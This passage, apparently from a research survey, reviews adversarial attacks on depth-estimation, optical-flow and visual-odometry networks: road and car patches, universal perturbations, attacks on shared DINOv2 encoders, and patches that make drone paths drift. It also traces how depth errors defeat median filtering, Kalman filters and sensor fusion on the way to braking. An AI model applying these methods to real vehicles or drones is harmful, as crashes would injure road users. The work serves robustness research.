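Evaluation programs often scale a predicted depth map so that its median matches the true median. This can hide the error an attack caused and introduce an error elsewhere. Suppose 60% of the pixels show a truck 10 meters away and the rest show a wall 30 meters away. An attack changes the truck's predicted depth to 20 meters and leaves the wall's at 30. The predicted median rises from 10 to 20 meters, so the program halves every value. This returns the truck to its correct depth of 10 meters but puts the wall at 15.

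Relative change, the measure used for the AdvRM road patch, avoids this rescaling but still depends on the unknown shift. Some models, including MiDaS and Depth Anything, also output inverse depth. An error that doubles a distance is a +100% change in depth but a −50% change in inverse depth, and converting exactly between the two requires the unknown shift.

### Six self-supervised networks

Mathew and colleagues ran the same attacks on six self-supervised networks, using KITTI images. Their loss targets the features inside the network:

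minimize Σ Wₗ · log(1 + Var(Fₗ × F̃ₗ))

Here Fₗ and F̃ₗ are the features in layer l for the clean and the attacked image, and Wₗ is the layer's weight. Lowering this variance weakens the dominant features and strengthens the others, which leaves the decoder with little information about the scene.

The table shows how much the error rose under a patch 100 pixels wide (about 2% of the image) and under a universal pattern of strength 0.05. RMSE depends more on distant parts of the scene, where errors are largest.

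| Network | Patch: RMSE | Patch: relative error | Universal pattern: RMSE | Universal pattern: relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFM | +50% | +34% | +34% | +51% |
| DDVO | +38% | +15% | +100% | +283% |
| B2F | +28% | +25% | +31% | +63% |
| SCSFM | +54% | +59% | +25% | +43% |
| MonoDepth | +37% | +30% | +31% | +64% |
| Monodepth2 | +26% | +35% | +101% | +152% |

SCSFM was the most vulnerable to the patch and the least vulnerable to the universal pattern. The ranking also depends on the error measure, since under the patch Monodepth2 had the smallest increase in RMSE but the second-largest increase in relative error. A single robustness score for each network would hide these differences.

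MonoDepth learned from stereo pairs, and the other five networks learned from video. MonoDepth's results are in the middle of the range and show no sign that stereo training makes a large difference, though one network is weak evidence. The study includes no supervised network for comparison.

### Do related networks share weaknesses?

Mathew and colleagues also tested each pattern on the other networks. A universal pattern made for one network raised another's RMSE by only 2% to 18%. Patches 72 pixels wide transferred better. Patches made for other networks raised Monodepth2's error by 10% to 12%, almost as much as its own patch did (13%), but Monodepth2's patch raised the other networks' errors by at most 6%. The study didn't test a random patch for comparison, so some of the apparent transfer may come from covering part of the scene.

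Wong and colleagues tested whether perturbations made to rescale the whole scene in a single image transfer between networks. The perturbations did not transfer between PackNet, which uses 3D convolutions, and the two Monodepth networks. Transfer between Monodepth and Monodepth2 was also poor, despite their similar architectures and losses, and it got worse as the perturbation bound increased. Wong and colleagues suspect that larger perturbations overfit to the network they target.

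They then optimized one perturbation against MonoDepth and Monodepth2 together. It fooled each network as well as a perturbation made for that network alone, at every bound they tried. Adding two separate perturbations together also worked on both at the smallest bound, but less well at larger ones. The two networks therefore share weaknesses that an attack on only one usually misses.

A joint perturbation, optimized against several models at once, helps an attacker who knows the target is one of a few available models. It may not help against an unknown model. Wong and colleagues tested theirs only on the two networks it targeted, and the AdvRM road patch barely transferred to other models even when Liu and colleagues optimized it against several at once.

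### Eight models and one road patch

AdvRM provides the broadest comparison of model families under one attack. The table gives the average relative increase in an obstacle's predicted depth and the share of its pixels whose predicted depth rose by more than 14%.

| Model | Training | Architecture | Average increase | Pixels affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthHints | Self-supervised | Convolutional | 1.12 | 94% |
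| Monodepth2 | Self-supervised | Convolutional | 2.49 | 98% |
| ManyDepth | Self-supervised | Convolutional | 0.92 | 94% |
| MiDaS | Supervised, mixed datasets | Transformer | 0.31 | 83% |
| AdaBins | Supervised | Transformer | 1.83 | over 99% |
| GLPN | Supervised | Transformer | 0.40 | 84% |
| Depth Anything | Foundation model | Transformer | 0.50 | 97% |
| DPT | Supervised | Transformer | 4.49 | over 99% |

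The three self-supervised models and the five supervised and foundation models have the same average, 1.51, but only because DPT's value is extreme. Without DPT, the other four average 0.76. The median is 1.12 for the self-supervised models and 0.50 for the supervised and foundation models, which favors the second group.

But every self-supervised model here is convolutional and every other model uses a transformer, so the differences in the table could come from either training or architecture. Liu and colleagues also varied the attack slightly between models. They ran 1,000 steps against MiDaS and DPT and 500 against the rest, and weighted the camouflage more heavily for some models than for others. The extra steps don't explain the ranking, because MiDaS was the least affected model and DPT the most.

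Depth Anything's average increase is a fifth of Monodepth2's, yet its depth estimates changed noticeably for nearly all of the obstacle's pixels. The smaller increase could reflect real resistance to the attack or a shift in the model's relative output. Chen and colleagues' generated objects also affected Depth Anything less than they affected four smaller networks. Results from two different attacks therefore suggest that it is less vulnerable than the networks it was compared with, although both studies measured relative change.

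A strong encoder doesn't seem to be enough to protect a depth model. Depth Anything's encoder started from the weights of DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, and Liu and colleagues cite the DINOv2 paper for DPT. If their DPT also uses DINOv2, the effect of the same patch differs ninefold between two models with closely related encoders.

### Training signal or architecture?

*Transformers in Unsupervised Structure-from-Motion* (Chawla et al., 2023) provides the clearest test of architecture because it keeps the training method fixed. It compares Monodepth2 with its usual kind of convolutional encoder and with a transformer, each trained three times. Both versions were about equally accurate on clean images. On DDAD, a driving dataset with distances of up to 250 meters, an untargeted PGD attack with a bound of 16 gray levels raised the convolutional version's RMSE from 13.3 to 22.4 meters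 and the transformer's from 13.2 to 18.4. On KITTI, the same attack raised RMSE to 7.9 meters for the convolutional version and 5.8 for a version with a different transformer.

This attack maximized the self-supervised training loss, which compares reconstructed images, rather than the depth error, so it may have missed more harmful perturbations. In a second attack, Chawla and colleagues optimized depth directly, with a mirrored or upside-down depth map as the target. The transformer's average error was then only 7% to 8% lower than the convolutional version's, a much smaller advantage than under the first attack.

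Results from image classification are also mixed. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) cites studies that found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, often because transformers rely less on fine detail, and others that found no difference when both were trained the same way.

There is even less evidence about the training signal. *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2023) comes closest to isolating its effect. It hardened the same network with either a self-supervised loss or estimated depth as the target, and the self-supervised version did better. However, both versions were trained on attacked images, so the comparison doesn't show whether ordinary self-supervised training makes a network safer. No study appears to have run a direct test,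 which would train one architecture twice on the same images, once with laser measurements and once with image reconstruction, and then run the same attack on both.

Training data may matter as much as either factor. RobustDepth, the network that best resisted whole-vehicle textures, had trained on simulated bad weather.

### Attacking a shared encoder

Foundation models create a different risk, because many applications use the same public encoder. An attacker can disrupt the encoder's features without knowing what the application does with them. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, solve

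maximize ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ over |δ| ≤ 8/255

where f(x) stands for the encoder's features for image x. The bound is eight gray levels. They compared this with an attack on the predicted depth itself, with 20 PGD steps for each. Every model consisted of a frozen encoder and a single trained layer that turned its features into depth. The table gives the RMSE in meters on NYU, a dataset of indoor scenes.

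| Encoder | Clean | Attack on the encoder | Attack on depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, base | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 |
| DINOv2, small | 0.49 | 1.54 | 2.60 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.46 | 1.29 | 2.74 |

DINOv2 improves on DINO mainly through larger and better training data. It is more accurate than DINO on clean images but less accurate under the direct attack, which increases the error of DINOv2's base version sixfold and triples DINO's.

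Silva and colleagues attacked the encoder's attention, which determines how much each part of the image draws on every other part. They altered the image to make its attention as different as possible from the original's. This raised the depth error to 1.50 meters for the small DINOv2 model and 1.35 meters for the base model, about the same as the feature attack. They argue that attention is the better target for depth because the task depends on spatial relations. Their attention attack did more harm than their own feature attack, but the results of Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest that a well-chosen feature attack does about as much.

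Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, showed that one perturbation can disrupt several tasks. They minimized the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked features after subtracting the average features of a set of training images. With an average change of roughly 2.5 gray levels, an attack on the small DINOv2 encoder lowered classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1% and the segmentation score from 81.4 to 11.6. An attack made for segmentation alone lowered the segmentation score slightly further, to 9.2, but left classification accuracy at 40.6%. Similar attacks on other encoders disrupted image captioning and visual question answering, but the paper did not measure depth.

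The attack only partly carried over when the target application had changed the encoder. After full fine-tuning for classification, a DINOv2 model classified 92.4% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 0.2% without fine-tuning. With LoRA, a less compute-intensive method that trains small additions to the encoder, accuracy on the attacked images was 10.4%.

Depth Anything's developers fine-tuned its encoder, so a perturbation computed on the public DINOv2 weights might have little effect on it, but this is an inference from classification. Depth Anything's own weights are also public, so an attacker can use those instead. WAFT, the optical-flow method described earlier, uses the frozen encoder of Depth Anything V2. A single perturbation computed on that encoder might disrupt both depth and flow, which would be worth testing.

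### Coping with new scenes and with attackers

Foundation models work well on scenes unlike their training data, but that doesn't mean they resist attacks. Pulfer and colleagues distinguish robustness to ordinary changes from security against an attacker. Strong blur lowered DINOv2's segmentation score only from 81.4 to 80.3, and JPEG compression lowered it to 81.2, but an attack on segmentation in the same test lowered it to 11.8.

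Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, tested nine depth models on ordinary scene changes that were not optimized to mislead a model. They generated 38 scenes and 13,693 variations of them by program, changing properties such as camera angle, lighting, and an object's material or shape. In the table, "error" is the average relative error and "instability" is the variance of that error across versions of a scene. Lower is better for both.

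| Model | Error | Instability | Instability, camera roll | Instability, lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Pro | 1.24 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| UniDepthV2 | 1.40 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| MoGe | 1.46 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 1.69 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Metric3D V2 | 1.70 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Depth Anything | 1.88 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Marigold | 2.17 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
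| MiDaS | 2.25 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| ZoeDepth | 2.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

The more accurate models were mostly more stable, but Depth Pro, the most accurate, was the least stable when the camera rolled. Camera changes were among the hardest changes for every model, while lighting changes did little harm. Partial occlusion was also difficult. When a chair was behind thin bars, Depth Anything V2 once predicted that its seat was nearly vertical.

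These scores reflect little of the error in distance, because Nugent and colleagues fitted a separate scale and shift to each object, using its true depth, before measuring the error. A model that places a chair at 4 meters when it is 2 meters away can still get a perfect score for that chair if it gets the shape right. This method suits a study of shape, but it would hide errors in distance, which matter most to a vehicle.

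A model that is stable under ordinary lighting changes can still be vulnerable to an attack that uses light. Depth Anything V2 was one of the two most stable models under the benchmark's lighting changes, but a projected light pattern tuned against it in a miniature room made most of a locker disappear from its depth map. The benchmark doesn't include patterns of that kind among its lighting changes.

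*The 3D Mirage* (2025) offers a possible reason for the gap. Foundation models generalize well partly because they rely on statistical regularities to fill in plausible depth where the image is ambiguous or deceptive. This reliance can also make them predict solid shapes on a flat surface. An attacker could exploit those regularities, although the study concerns illusions and changes of context, not optimized perturbations.

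More recent work has not filled this gap for depth. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) uses a DINOv2 depth model to examine how well changes in an encoder's features predict depth errors, but all nine types of perturbation it covers are ordinary rather than adversarial.

No published attack appears to have been optimized against Marigold or Metric3D, so it is unclear how their vulnerability compares with Monodepth2's. Marigold adapts an image generator that builds its output over several steps, and an attacker may have to compute gradients through all of them. The attack would then need more computation, but that would not by itself make the model robust.

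## How does a wrong depth or motion estimate reach distance, speed and braking?

A vehicle does not brake in response to a whole depth map. Its software first reduces the map to a few numbers about the obstacle ahead, and an error in the map matters only if it survives this reduction. In a simple driver-assistance system, the software

- detects the obstacle and marks its pixels in the image (the mask)
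- takes the mean or median of the predicted depths inside the mask as the distance d
- follows d from frame to frame to get the closing speed v, the rate at which the distance shrinks
- divides d by v to get the time to collision
- warns the driver or brakes when the time or the distance falls below a threshold.

Reddy and Liu (2026), in *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, describe a system that measures distance from the characters on license plates. Its Kalman filter combines each new measurement with a prediction based on earlier ones to estimate the distance, closing speed and time to collision, so an error in the measured distance can affect all three. Their companion paper, *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (Reddy and Liu, 2026), cites US performance standards that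 require a forward collision warning once the time to collision is 2.4 seconds or less.

Using the median depth of an object's pixels instead of the mean stops some attacks. Suppose a patch changes the estimated depth of a quarter of a car's pixels from 7 to 40 meters and leaves the rest at 7. The mean rises to about 15 meters, but the median stays at 7. Zhou and colleagues used the mean in their lens tests, while Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, used the median for stop signs seen by a depth camera on a small test car.

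A median gives no protection once an attack shifts the depth estimates of more than half of the pixels. In tests by Cheng and colleagues on Monodepth2, a patch optimized only for its own area changed the estimated depth of 23% of the car's pixels by at least 10 meters. Optimizing for the whole car and searching for the best position raised this share to 65%.

### Depth maps as point clouds

Some systems keep more of the depth map. They turn it into a cloud of 3D points, like the output of a laser scanner, so that a detector built for laser data can find objects in it. For a pixel at (x, y), measured from the center of the image, with predicted depth Z and focal length f, the point's sideways and vertical positions are

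X = x · Z / f

Y = y · Z / f

A wrong depth estimate changes an object's size in the point cloud as well as its distance. A car 1.8 meters wide and 7 meters away becomes about 6.2 meters wide if the network places it at 24 meters. If only some of the car's pixels get the wrong depth, their points separate from the rest and distort the car's shape.

Cheng and colleagues tested this route with PointPillars, a point-cloud detector that found the unpatched car in all 100 edited scenes. They counted an attack as successful when the detector missed the patched car. The table gives the success rate by the share of the car's rear that the patch covered.

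| Patch size | Monodepth2 | DepthHints | ManyDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| Two ninths | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| One third | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The size of the depth error doesn't explain these rates. The smallest patch changed ManyDepth's predictions by 6.31 meters on average, compared with 16.84 meters for Monodepth2, yet the detector missed the car more often with ManyDepth. A moderate but uneven error may be enough to destroy the shape the detector uses to recognize a car.

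The road test gave a similar result. The detector found the car in 90.70% of 1,291 frames without the patch and in 5.16% of 1,278 frames with it. The rate fell from 98% to 10% on the first route, from 86% to 3% on the second and from 87% to 2% on the third. The drives with and without the patch were separate, but differences in traffic or light are unlikely to explain such a large drop on every route.

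This is strong evidence that a depth attack can make an object disappear for the next program in the chain, but weaker evidence that it would cause a collision. Cheng and colleagues write that the vehicle would keep approaching until it crashed, but they did not connect the detector to a tracker, a planner or brakes. Many vehicles also run a detector directly on the camera image, which might still detect the car. In tests by He and colleagues, for example, scratched lenses shifted the distances estimated by such image-based 3D detectors by at most 8.5%, far less than they shifted the estimates from depth networks.

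### Constant and growing errors

For a system that tracks a single distance, the effect of an error depends on how it changes over time. Let b be the relative depth error, so that the system measures (1 + b)d when the true distance is d. The closing speed is the rate at which the measured distance shrinks, and the product rule gives

inferred speed = (1 + b)v − d · b′

where b′ is the change in b per second. Dividing the measured distance by this speed gives

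inferred time to collision = (1 + b)d / [(1 + b)v − d · b′]

If b is constant, b′ is zero and the factor 1 + b cancels, which leaves the true value d/v, but the distance is still wrong. The errors in the next table are made up for illustration. The vehicle is 20 meters from the obstacle and approaches it at 10 meters per second.

| Error b now | Change in b per second | Inferred distance | Inferred speed | Inferred time to collision |
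|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 m | 10 m/s | 2 s |
| +0.3 | 0 | 26 m | 13 m/s | 2 s |
| 0 | +0.3 | 20 m | 4 m/s | 5 s |
| 0 | +0.5 | 20 m | 0 | none |
| 0 | −0.3 | 20 m | 16 m/s | 1.25 s |

In the third row the distance is exactly right, but the system infers 5 seconds to collision when only 2 remain. The inferred time is well above the 2.4-second warning threshold. If the vehicle keeps its speed and the error keeps growing at the same rate, the inferred time falls to 2.4 seconds about half a second later, when the obstacle is less than 15 meters away. The last row shows the opposite failure, which could make a vehicle brake too early or too hard.

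A constant error cancels out of the time to collision only if the speed is calculated from the same distance estimates. For a stationary obstacle, a vehicle could use its own wheel speed instead. With b = +0.3, it would then calculate 26 / 10 = 2.6 seconds and give no warning yet. A system that brakes at a fixed distance would also react late. With a threshold of 20 meters, it would start braking at a true distance of about 15 meters.

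Nearly constant errors also occur without an attacker. Reddy and Liu note that some systems assume a width for the vehicle ahead, and that an error in this width leads directly to an error in the estimated distance. If the real car is 10% wider than assumed, it appears about 10% too close at any distance.

An extra lens should also produce a nearly constant relative error. According to the optics formula used by Zhou and colleagues, one of their concave lenses should make a vehicle appear 27% farther away at 6, 9 and 12 meters. On the test car's camera, the estimates at those distances were 7.73, 10.89 and 12.86 meters with the lens and 6.50, 8.60 and 11.67 meters without it. From 12 to 6 meters, the estimate fell by 5.13 meters with the lens and 5.17 meters without it, so the lens would hardly have changed the inferred speed even though it increased the estimated distance.

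The error caused by the patch from Cheng and colleagues appears to grow as the car gets closer. The patch added about 17 meters to the car's estimated distance at 7 meters, and more than 3 meters everywhere between 7 and 35 meters. If the error at 35 meters was close to 3 meters, the estimate would fall only from 38 to 24 meters while the true distance fell from 35 to 7. The average closing speed would then appear to be about half its true value. This is a rough calculation from results on edited still images, and nobody measured the inferred speed.

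Other errors may grow and then shrink during an approach. The scratches that He and colleagues tested had the most effect between 15 and 30 meters, so a scratch that makes a vehicle look farther away could make the closing speed look too low as the error grows and too high as it shrinks.

### Motion without expansion

Time to collision doesn't require a depth network, because an object grows in the image as it gets closer. If h is its height in the image and h′ the growth per second, then

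time to collision = h / h′

for a constant closing speed. Neither the distance nor the object's real size appears in the formula. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation* applies the same relation to the height of a license plate to calculate closing speed from a known distance.

Optical flow captures this growth as expansion, with the object's left edge moving left and right edge moving right. The movement can be small. At 30 frames per second, 2 seconds are 60 frames, so an object 100 pixels wide grows by about 1.7 pixels per frame. If the object is centered in the direction of travel, each edge moves outward by only 0.83 pixels per frame.

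An attack that erases the flow also erases this expansion, so the estimated time to collision becomes infinite. The faint perturbations that Schmalfuss and colleagues optimized against RAFT reduced its average flow on KITTI from 32.37 to 3.54 pixels. If every vector shrank in the same proportion, a time to collision of 2 seconds would be estimated as about 18 seconds. The remaining flow may not keep its original pattern, so the actual estimate could be quite different.

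The average end-point error does not measure this kind of damage well. An error that moves both edges 10 pixels to the right leaves the object's estimated growth unchanged, whereas an error of 0.83 pixels towards the center at each edge removes it. Software can get a larger signal by comparing frames further apart, but this takes longer, and an attack that affects every frame would persist.

Programs unrelated to braking also use optical flow. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, attacked a network that recognizes human actions, such as rowing or archery, from the flow between 11 video frames. This was a year before Ranjan and colleagues attacked the flow estimates themselves. Classical flow methods provided no usable gradient, so Inkawhich and colleagues calculated the flow with FlowNet2, which let them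 trace the classifier's loss back through the flow network to the pixels. Most frames contribute to two flow fields, so they added the two gradients.

At the weakest strength tested, a single gradient step on all 11 frames lowered accuracy from 74.01% to 25.74%. An iterative version changed one frame at a time, starting with the most influential, and recalculated the gradient after each change. It lowered accuracy to 3.80% and altered about three frames on average when it succeeded. The single-step attack made the classifier label one rowing clip as breaststroke with 98% confidence.

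The attack transferred poorly to classifiers that used classical flow methods. At the weakest strength, the single-step version lowered accuracy from 69.61% to 65.34% with TV-L1 and from 68.94% to 68.26% with Farneback. At seven times that strength, accuracy fell below 30% with both. Inkawhich and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy but not how much the flow changed, so it is unclear whether the attack needed large flow errors or only a small, well-placed change.

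### What absorbs an error

Averaging reduces errors that vary between measurements, but it does much less against an attack that pushes every measurement the same way. Inkawhich and colleagues classified whole videos by averaging the predictions for several groups of frames. An iterative attack still reduced accuracy from 80.96% to 3.91% at the weakest strength, because it could alter as many groups as necessary.

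Filtering over time has a similar limit. Some filtering is unavoidable, since at 20 frames per second a random jump of half a meter between frames would look like a speed of 10 meters per second. A Kalman filter can smooth out such jumps, but in the illustration above, an error growing by 0.3 per second adds only 0.3 meters per frame, which the filter processes as a slower approach to the obstacle. Tsai and colleagues note that the Kalman filter in their comparison assumes roughly Gaussian noise and does not explicitly address deliberate or intermittent corruption.

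Tracking can also fill gaps when a detector loses an object. The best evidence comes from attacks on stop signs. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested five combinations of a published attack and a detector. They filmed altered signs on a real road, measured how often each detector missed them at each distance, and reproduced these rates in a driving simulator. The most effective attack hid the sign in 71.2% of cases on average, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

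The average success rates did not show how much distance mattered. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 meters to stop. One attack had an average success rate of 53.1%, but the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames taken 15 to 20 meters away, so the tracker had registered the sign before the car had to brake. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the vehicle's braking and the relevant distances, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points.

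The first result may be somewhat too reassuring because the simulation dropped detections at random. A tracker can easily bridge scattered misses, but a real patch may hide a sign for many frames in a row. Depth attacks also differ from these attacks because a tracker can use its last prediction when a detection is missing, whereas a false depth gives it a new, wrong measurement in every frame.

Cheng and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both placed the target car 7 meters from the camera because they took this as the braking distance at 25 miles per hour. Stopping in 7 meters from that speed requires a deceleration of about 0.9 g, close to the limit of ordinary tires on dry asphalt, and allows no distance for reaction time. With the gentler braking implied by the figure from Wang and colleagues, the approaching vehicle would need more than 10 meters. Errors at longer range, where patches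 usually have less effect, therefore matter more for a timely stop than the large errors at 7 meters.

An attack also has to last long enough. Tsai and colleagues used an adversarial patch to suppress a test car's detection of a stop sign. In a separate test of duration, a patch lasting half a second prevented a correct stop in 50% of cases, one second in 90% and three seconds in all of them. Covering 30% or 60% of the sign never prevented a stop. The effective patches covered at least 90%, and at that size even a blank sheet might hide the sign. The experiment therefore tests the car's response to a missing sign more than it tests adversarial patterns.

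Radar and laser scanners measure distance directly, so they can reduce these errors, but how much they help depends on how the software combines the measurements. Reddy and Liu give noisier measurements less weight. This is sensible for ordinary faults, but an attacked depth estimate can be steady and wrong. Suppose one sensor measures 20 meters with a standard deviation of 1 meter, and an attacked network estimates 30 meters with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives (20 × 1 + 30 × 4) / 5 = 28 meters, close to the network's wrong estimate. Reddy and Liu avoid this in their own system by using the license plate to set the depth network's scale.

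Using more cameras doesn't necessarily prevent the error. Zhou and colleagues put a lens on the middle of three front cameras and stitched the three images together. Monodepth2's depth map of the combined image still contained the false depth.

### Measured and inferred consequences

Many papers infer a crash from a depth error. Guesmi and colleagues, for example, consider a vehicle that needs 24 meters to stop and say their patch could make a car 20 meters away appear more than 31 meters away. They infer the collision from these distances, and the 31-meter figure comes from the same doubtful conversion from disparity as their other figures in meters. The next table lists tests that went beyond the depth or flow estimate.

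| Study | Target of the attack | Last step tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Monocular depth | 3D detection on real roads | Car found in 5% of frames |
| Zhou and colleagues | Monocular depth | Simulated driving with an edited depth map | One crash shown, no rates |
| Zheng and colleagues | Monocular depth | Simulated driving with an image-based detector | Collisions in 24% to 42% of cases |
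| Inkawhich and colleagues | Action recognition through flow | Classification | Accuracy down from 74% to 4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Stop-sign detection | Simulated driving | No violations with published attacks |
| Tsai and colleagues | Stop-sign detection | Driving a small test car | Correct stops down from 30 of 30 to 5 of 30 |

Zhou and colleagues wrote the false distance into the simulator's depth map themselves, so their crash tests only the later part of the chain.

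Zheng and colleagues tested the everyday objects of π-Jack in AWSIM, a driving simulator connected to Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without other traffic, the vehicle changed lanes improperly in 63.4% of cases, braked abruptly in 55.0%, and left its course and hit something in 23.9%. With traffic, it collided with vehicles or pedestrians in 42.4%. All these rates were zero without the attack. In one scene, a ladder made a distant building appear to block the road. The vehicle braked abruptly and another vehicle hit it from behind, so making something look too close can be as dangerous as making it look too far away.

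These are control outcomes, but they don't show that a wrong depth map caused them. Autoware used BEVDet, a 3D detector that works from camera images, not the depth networks the attack targeted. Zheng and colleagues argue that such detectors estimate depth implicitly, but the vehicle may also have reacted to the added object itself.

Their test of road segmentation, which marks the drivable part of an image, raises a similar doubt. The overlap between the predicted and the true road fell from 0.942 to 0.867. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the false depth, but this kind of segmentation network normally takes only the image as input, so the new object could have caused the errors directly.

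An attack on stereo depth estimation has made real devices lose control. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes a light-based attack that creates false obstacles at apparent distances of 0.5 to 16 meters. The attack targeted two commercial stereo cameras and a DJI drone, and worked from up to 15 meters away at night and 8 meters by day. In simulation and in physical tests, the attacked devices went out of control as soon as the attack began. This confirms that false depth can affect a machine's controls, but stereo cameras calculate distance by matching two views, so the tests don't show how often an attack on a monocular network would have the same effect.

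## Can attacks corrupt a camera's estimate of its own movement?

A drone or car that navigates by camera must track its own movement as well as detect what lies ahead. Visual odometry estimates this movement by comparing each frame with the next, calculating how the camera turned and moved between them, and combining these small movements into a path. It is most useful where satellite positioning works poorly, such as indoors or between tall buildings.

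Learned systems use neural networks to compare frames. TartanVO first estimates the optical flow between two frames, then predicts the camera's rotation and translation from the flow. Other networks, such as the pose networks trained alongside self-supervised depth models, predict the movement directly from the two frames. Older systems detect distinctive points, such as corners, match them between frames and use geometry to calculate the movement from the matches.

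### How small errors add up

If Rₜ is the estimated rotation in step t and qₜ the estimated translation, the camera's position after n steps is

q₁ + R₁q₂ + R₁R₂q₃ + … + R₁R₂…Rₙ₋₁qₙ

An error in one translation shifts the rest of the estimated path by a fixed amount, but an error in one rotation turns the rest of the path. The table shows how far to the side the estimated position ends up for a car that drives straight ahead at half a meter per frame.

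| Error in each frame | After 100 frames (50 m) | After 200 frames (100 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm, always to the left | 1 m | 2 m |
| 1 cm, randomly left or right | typically 0.1 m | typically 0.14 m |
| 0.1° turn, always to the left | 4.4 m | 17 m |
| 0.1° turn, randomly left or right | typically 0.5 m | typically 1.4 m |

An attack doesn't need a large error in any single frame if the errors all point the same way, because they add up across frames, whereas random errors partly cancel. With a repeated rotation error, the sideways shift in the camera's estimated position roughly quadruples when the distance travelled doubles.

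### False turns and false reversals

*Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Pose Estimation* (Chawla, Varma and colleagues, 2022) attacked the pose network of SC-Depth, a self-supervised system that learns depth and camera movement together. The attacks used PGD on pairs of KITTI frames. One targeted attack was meant to reverse the sign of every turn, another to make the car appear to drive backwards, and a third to invert the whole movement. The next table shows how many times larger the error in estimated movement between consecutive frames became on two test drives, with pixel changes of up to four gray levels.

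| False movement | Translation error | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the opposite way | 4.83 and 5.75 | 18.46 and 17.83 |
| Driving backwards | 2.16 and 2.30 | 3.65 and 3.16 |
| Whole movement inverted | 1.51 and 3.07 | 8.35 and 7.75 |

Reversing the turns did the most damage, putting loops into the estimated path even with changes of one gray level. Making the car appear to drive backwards was harder. A complete reversal would put each translation off by twice the distance traveled. The attack raised the error to about 2.3 times its usual value, which is far too small for a complete reversal unless the network was already nearly useless. The attack took only five steps at this strength, so a longer search might have come closer.

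An untargeted attack was much weaker. It maximized the network's training loss rather than the error in the estimated movement. With changes of up to 16 gray levels, it multiplied the errors by only 2.5 to 3.3.

The depth and pose networks were trained together, but perturbations made for either one raised the other's errors by at most 4%. Chawla and colleagues conclude that an attacker's access to one network doesn't endanger the other. However, they didn't try a targeted attack on both networks at once, which Wong and colleagues did successfully with two depth networks.

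The perturbed images were also tested on two other pose networks. G2S is convolutional like SC-Depth but learns scale from GPS data, and MT-SfMLearner uses a transformer. The untargeted perturbations did not transfer. The targeted ones made both networks drift more but left the overall shape of the path intact. The evidence is plotted paths, with no numerical error values.

These attacks require access to the image stream. *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (2025) instead puts a disc with a radially symmetric pattern behind an object viewed by several cameras. A pattern with six identical segments looks the same after every 60-degree turn, so a network can't tell from the disc alone which way the camera has moved around it. A similar ambiguity makes striped patches effective against optical flow. The disc disrupted several pose models, both in edited images and in physical tests.

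### One patch for a whole path

Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, optimized a patch that stays in one place while the camera moves past it. The program calculates how the patch P would look in each frame:

frame with patch = H(P) · (I₁ − I₀) + I₀

Here H(P) is the patch in perspective from the camera's position, and I₀ and I₁ are the same frame with the patch area black in I₀ and white in I₁. The patch's colors therefore stay between the darkest and brightest values in the scene, which accounts for lighting and material.

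The attack maximizes the distance between the estimated and the true end of the path:

‖ q(δ̂₁δ̂₂…δ̂ₙ) − q(δ₁δ₂…δₙ) ‖

where δ̂ₜ is the estimated movement in step t, δₜ the true one, and q(…) the translation part of the combined movement. This objective rewards errors that add up and gives no credit for errors that cancel. During optimization, the program sums it over shorter sections of the path as well. Using only sections that begin at the starting point worked best on the paths used for optimization, while using all sections worked best on unseen paths.

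Nemcovsky and colleagues attacked TartanVO. They gave it the true length of every movement, which a vehicle could estimate from its speed, so the attack could change only its estimates of rotation and direction of travel. Their simulated drone flew 100 paths of about 10 meters, each lasting two seconds, towards a patch on a building 50 meters away. The patch was 30 meters square and filled 22% of the image on average.

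The real recordings come from 48 flights of a small drone in an indoor arena, where a motion-capture system measured its position. A patch of 1.92 by 1.24 meters, filling about 9% of the image, was added to the recorded frames by computer, so the experiment tests real camera images and movements but not a printed patch. The table gives the error at the end of the path as a percentage of the distance traveled.

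| Condition | Simulation, 10 m | Real recordings, 1.56 m |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | about 26% | about 15% |
| Separate patch for each path | 103% | 34% |
| One patch for all paths | 80% | 22% |
| One patch, tested on unseen paths | 61% | 19% |

Random patches and scrambled versions of the best patch slightly reduced the error in both settings, so the damage comes from the pattern's structure, not its colors or the area it covers. In the test on unseen paths, the drone started from positions not used in the optimization, but the scene and the patch's location stayed the same. An attacker who controls a billboard on a known route would face similar conditions.

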